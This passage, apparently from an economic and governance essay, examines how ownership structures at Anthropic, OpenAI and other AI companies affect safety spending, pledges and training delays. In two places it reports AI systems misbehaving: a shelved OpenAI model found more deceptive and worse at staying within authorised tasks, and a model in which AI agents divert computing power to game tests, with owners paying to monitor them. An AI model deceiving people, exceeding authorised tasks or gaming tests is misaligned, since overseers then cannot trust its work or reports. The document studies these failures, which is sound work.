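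The founders' financial stake is much smaller than their voting power. Lichtenberg reports that each of the seven owns about 240 million shares, which together come to roughly 10% of the company. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave them with about 2% of the company. If a delay reduced the company's value by $10 billion, they would lose about $1 billion between them today, or $200 million after keeping the pledge. Their small stake reduces what they would lose by being cautious, but also what they would lose from an expensive mistake.

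It is hard to tell how independent the trust is. Its trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and the arrangement partly resembles the way democracies protect monetary policy from elections. But *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that the trustees serve one-year terms and that the trust agreement isn't public. When loops described the board in October, before the listing, one of the trust's four board seats was empty. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three others, and the chief executive could break a tie.

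Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Apart from Bernanke, the trustees are a health charity's chief executive, the head of a national security think tank and a physicist.

### OpenAI's foundation

In October 2025 OpenAI became a public benefit corporation controlled by the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, which owns 26% of it but can appoint and remove every director. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) explains that the foundation's safety committee can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

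However, many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board and may find it hard to ignore its profits. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, is an exception. Inside the company, a safety group makes recommendations, but chief executive Sam Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

OpenAI's earlier non-profit board had the legal power to dismiss Altman and used it in November 2023. Most of the staff threatened to leave, investors put pressure on the board, and Altman was back within days. Most of the directors who had removed him then left. An independent review found that the board dismissed him because of a breakdown in trust, not a concern about safety. The investors had no votes and the board owed them no duty, but they helped reverse its decision because OpenAI needed their money and its staff. In selectorate theory's terms, the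 staff and investors were the coalition whose support Altman needed to keep his job.

### What the companies disclose

No leading AI company publishes a full safety budget. Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta report their research and development spending, but not how much of it goes to AI safety. The few available figures include Anthropic's 6% of research computing power and OpenAI's 20% monitoring overhead, which can't be compared because they measure different things.

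Staff numbers are a little easier to find. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards during 2026, and is now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. The move probably slows model development. But security also protects the company's trade secrets, and safeguards against misuse protect its reputation, so not all of these people will be working on loss of control.

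Charitable funds hold larger sums, but the money counts as AI safety spending only once it is spent on AI safety. Anthropic has put about 5% of its shares, worth about $70 billion at the offer price, into a Public Benefit Fund. OpenAI's foundation said in October 2025 that it would spend $25 billion on curing diseases and on making society more resilient to AI, but did not say how much would go to each.

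In July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a new "superalignment" team that would work out how to control AI systems far more capable than people. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned in May 2024, saying the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to products. OpenAI broke up the team the same month. Fortune, citing people familiar with the team's work, reported that it never received anything close to the promised share.

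The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered a fifth of a supply of computing power that was about to grow very quickly. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, said in January 2026 that the company's computing power had risen from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. A fifth of the 2023 figure is about 2% of the 2025 figure. OpenAI had no public shareholders and a non-profit controlled it, so pressure from quarterly reporting can't explain why it broke the pledge.

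### Delays and dropped promises

Delaying a product is better evidence than a pledge because outsiders can see what the company gives up. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to authorised tasks. Those faults also make a model a worse product, so OpenAI may have lost less by holding it back than it seems. The company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

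Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model is harder to explain as ordinary quality control, because there was no faulty product to fix. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's revenue as $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 45% from the previous quarter. If this growth depends entirely on new models, and a six-week delay pushes all future revenue back by six weeks, revenue would be about 16% lower at any given time. The delay would therefore cost at most roughly $2.7 billion a quarter at the third quarter's level. Anthropic could easily afford that, since it had about $131 billion in hand even before it sold shares to the public.

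The greater harm may be to the company's position in the race. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage from Amodei's essay in which he says that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A company with a three-month lead over its nearest rival would lose half of it in a six-week pause.

The delay may add very little safety by itself. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled it as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or about one day for every two or three weeks of delay. Smaller-scale research at Anthropic continues during the delay, as does all work at its rivals. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls the essay a step in the right direction but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown.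 He wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate a slowdown with China.

The forecast leaves out what Anthropic does with the time. Six weeks spent protecting the new model from theft could be valuable even if the model's abilities arrive almost on schedule. Anthropic's example could also influence other companies or legislators, though nobody can yet say whether it has.

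Anthropic's other new restriction is milder than the law it wants. Amodei proposes requiring companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to develop the next one, but Nolan reports that Anthropic itself will try a 14-day wait.

Investors' reaction to the delay is even weaker evidence than one day's trading usually is. Rumours had spread over the preceding weekend that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption with AI. The company hasn't confirmed the rumours and some experts doubt them, but they may have moved the share price more than the delay did.

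In February 2026 Anthropic revised its safety policy and dropped a unilateral commitment it had made in the original 2023 version, to stop training more capable models if its safety measures couldn't keep up. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told TIME that it wouldn't help anyone if Anthropic stopped while competitors pressed ahead.

Anthropic was still private, nine months from its first day of trading, when it dropped its promise to pause. It delayed a training run eleven days after listing. A theory based on stock market pressure would predict the reverse. The timing doesn't rule out such pressure, because managers who expect to sell shares within a year may already care what future buyers will think. The two decisions also differ in that the old policy committed the company in advance, while its leaders could make, extend or reverse the delay as they liked.

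Anthropic also turned down business that February. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company refused to let the American government use its models for every lawful purpose, because that would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using its technology. The dispute was mostly about what people might do with AI, not loss of control, but it shows that Anthropic's leaders will sometimes accept a large loss for a principle.

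### Investors who wait for data centres

Stock market investors have been patient about long-term AI spending. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that, by Bloomberg's count, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, mostly on data centres, equipment and energy. Some of the leases run for 30 years. Alphabet and Meta now have negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more cash on running and expanding their businesses than those businesses bring in.

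Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan as much as $740 billion in capital spending for 2026, according to figures collected by Fortune, up from about $410 billion in 2025. Amazon, which no founder controls, plans to spend the most. So companies that answer to ordinary shareholders are investing in the future at least as heavily as those controlled by their founders.

Anthropic's buyers have accepted a similar bet. Mowshowitz estimates that the company has committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power, about twelve times its annualized third-quarter revenue.

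Investors willing to wait this long could also tolerate a large safety budget. One per cent of the four companies' planned capital spending would be $7.4 billion, more than 80 times what the British institute gets in a year.

A data centre differs from safety research in three ways unrelated to time: investors can see it, it earns money for its owner, and rivals can't use it for free. Much safety research is hard for outsiders to judge, and Stein's model predicts the deepest cuts to spending of that kind.

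### Impatience or competition?

Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. If someone believes that and also expects very powerful AI within a few years, the danger's distance in time can't explain why he would ignore it. Even with an annual discount factor of 0.90, a loss three years from now keeps 73% of its weight.

The October filing points to competition instead. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's central business plan is to have AI develop better AI, and the company warns in the filing that it will lose to its rivals if this plan fails. He also took the filing to mean that Anthropic would not slow down alone. A month later, Anthropic delayed its next training run.

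Employees elsewhere describe the same pressure. *Import AI 467*, by Anthropic co-founder Clark, reproduces a statement that about 1,337 people signed, including senior figures at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. They wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research, and asked the American government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing that automation. Their employers include a private company, listed companies with powerful founders and a company with a trust, so the pressure doesn't depend much on who owns the shares.

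Even an owner who doesn't discount the future at all would refuse to pay alone for safety research if too much of the benefit went to other companies. Suppose five AI companies are each worth $1 trillion, and a $10 billion research programme would cut the chance of a disaster that ruins all of them by half a percentage point. Paying for the programme alone would save a company only $5 billion in expected losses, so none would do it. If the five split the cost equally, each would pay $2 billion for the same $5 billion benefit.

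Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, builds a related problem into a model of a whole economy. Firms hand computing capacity to AI agents, which divert some of it from useful work to a task of their own, such as scoring well on a test without solving the real problem. The more capacity all the agents divert, the likelier a disaster that hits every firm. People can then expect to keep this fraction of their income:

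1 − q + ρ × q

Here q is the probability of the disaster and ρ is the fraction of output that survives it. If q is 5% and ρ is 0.6, the expected fraction of output remaining is 98%. Owners account for that expected 2% loss when deciding how much AI to install. But each firm is too small to affect q noticeably, so its owner treats q as fixed. Together, the owners can therefore install more AI than is best for them, even though nobody in the basic model is short-sighted.

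In Pinter's model, owners can also pay to check what their agents are doing. Extra checking doesn't always help. When all firms check more, the agents do more useful work, which raises wages, makes useful work less profitable and gives the agents a reason to divert capacity again. It works better if all firms together shift a little money from new AI capacity to checking, because this reduces the danger without reducing useful output. The case against heavy investment doesn't always hold, though, since in one example with two industries, one of them invests too little in AI.

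Companies can also use competition as an excuse for not spending more on safety. In Gan's model, a company could move computing power from customers to safety research without falling behind in the race, and nothing stops Anthropic or OpenAI from doing more of this. A company that wants to slow down but fears its rivals should at least support rules that bind everyone. Amodei does so at least in words, since the Associated Press reported that he wants a law to block the training or release of models whose abilities outpace their safety measures.

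Amodei also thinks competition can promote safety. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practices made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. This is plausible while skilled researchers are scarce and care about safety. But he concedes that the method works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

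### Ownership and conduct

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, asks a panel of experts to grade AI companies on safety. The table shows some of the grades from its winter 2025 index alongside each company's current owners.

| Company | Who can outvote outside investors | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Seven founders, with a trust that elects most directors | C+ |
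| OpenAI | A non-profit foundation | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's two founders | C |
| xAI | Elon Musk | D |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | D |

All five companies are protected from outside shareholders, yet their grades range from near the top of the index to near the bottom. Founders with extra votes control both Google DeepMind, which got a C, and Meta, which got a D. The two companies with the best grades are the two where a body with a public purpose chooses most or all of the directors. That fits the idea that the goals of the people in control matter more than how secure their control is. No company got better than a D for its plans to keep control of much more capable systems.

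The grades reward companies for publishing their policies, which is not the same as spending on safety, and they predate both delays and Anthropic's withdrawn commitment. Some experts would also reject the ranking. In November 2026 a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI company.

A more basic problem is that the comparison has no control group. A fair test would need several leading developers that ordinary shareholders could take over, and there are none. Microsoft and Amazon train their own models, but neither leads the field, and the index didn't grade them. Founders also choose their company's structure, and the people who set up Anthropic's trust already worried about AI, so good conduct there could come from their beliefs rather than the trust.

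Anthropic's listing comes closest to a before-and-after test, because the founders are the same people, but it changed less than it might have. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* describes the founders' extra votes, which they did not have before, as a way to insulate them from outside shareholders. The company now has a public share price, but its new shareholders can't remove the founders. The share price may affect employees more than the founders, because many employees own shares and can leave for a rival, as OpenAI's staff threatened to do in 2023.
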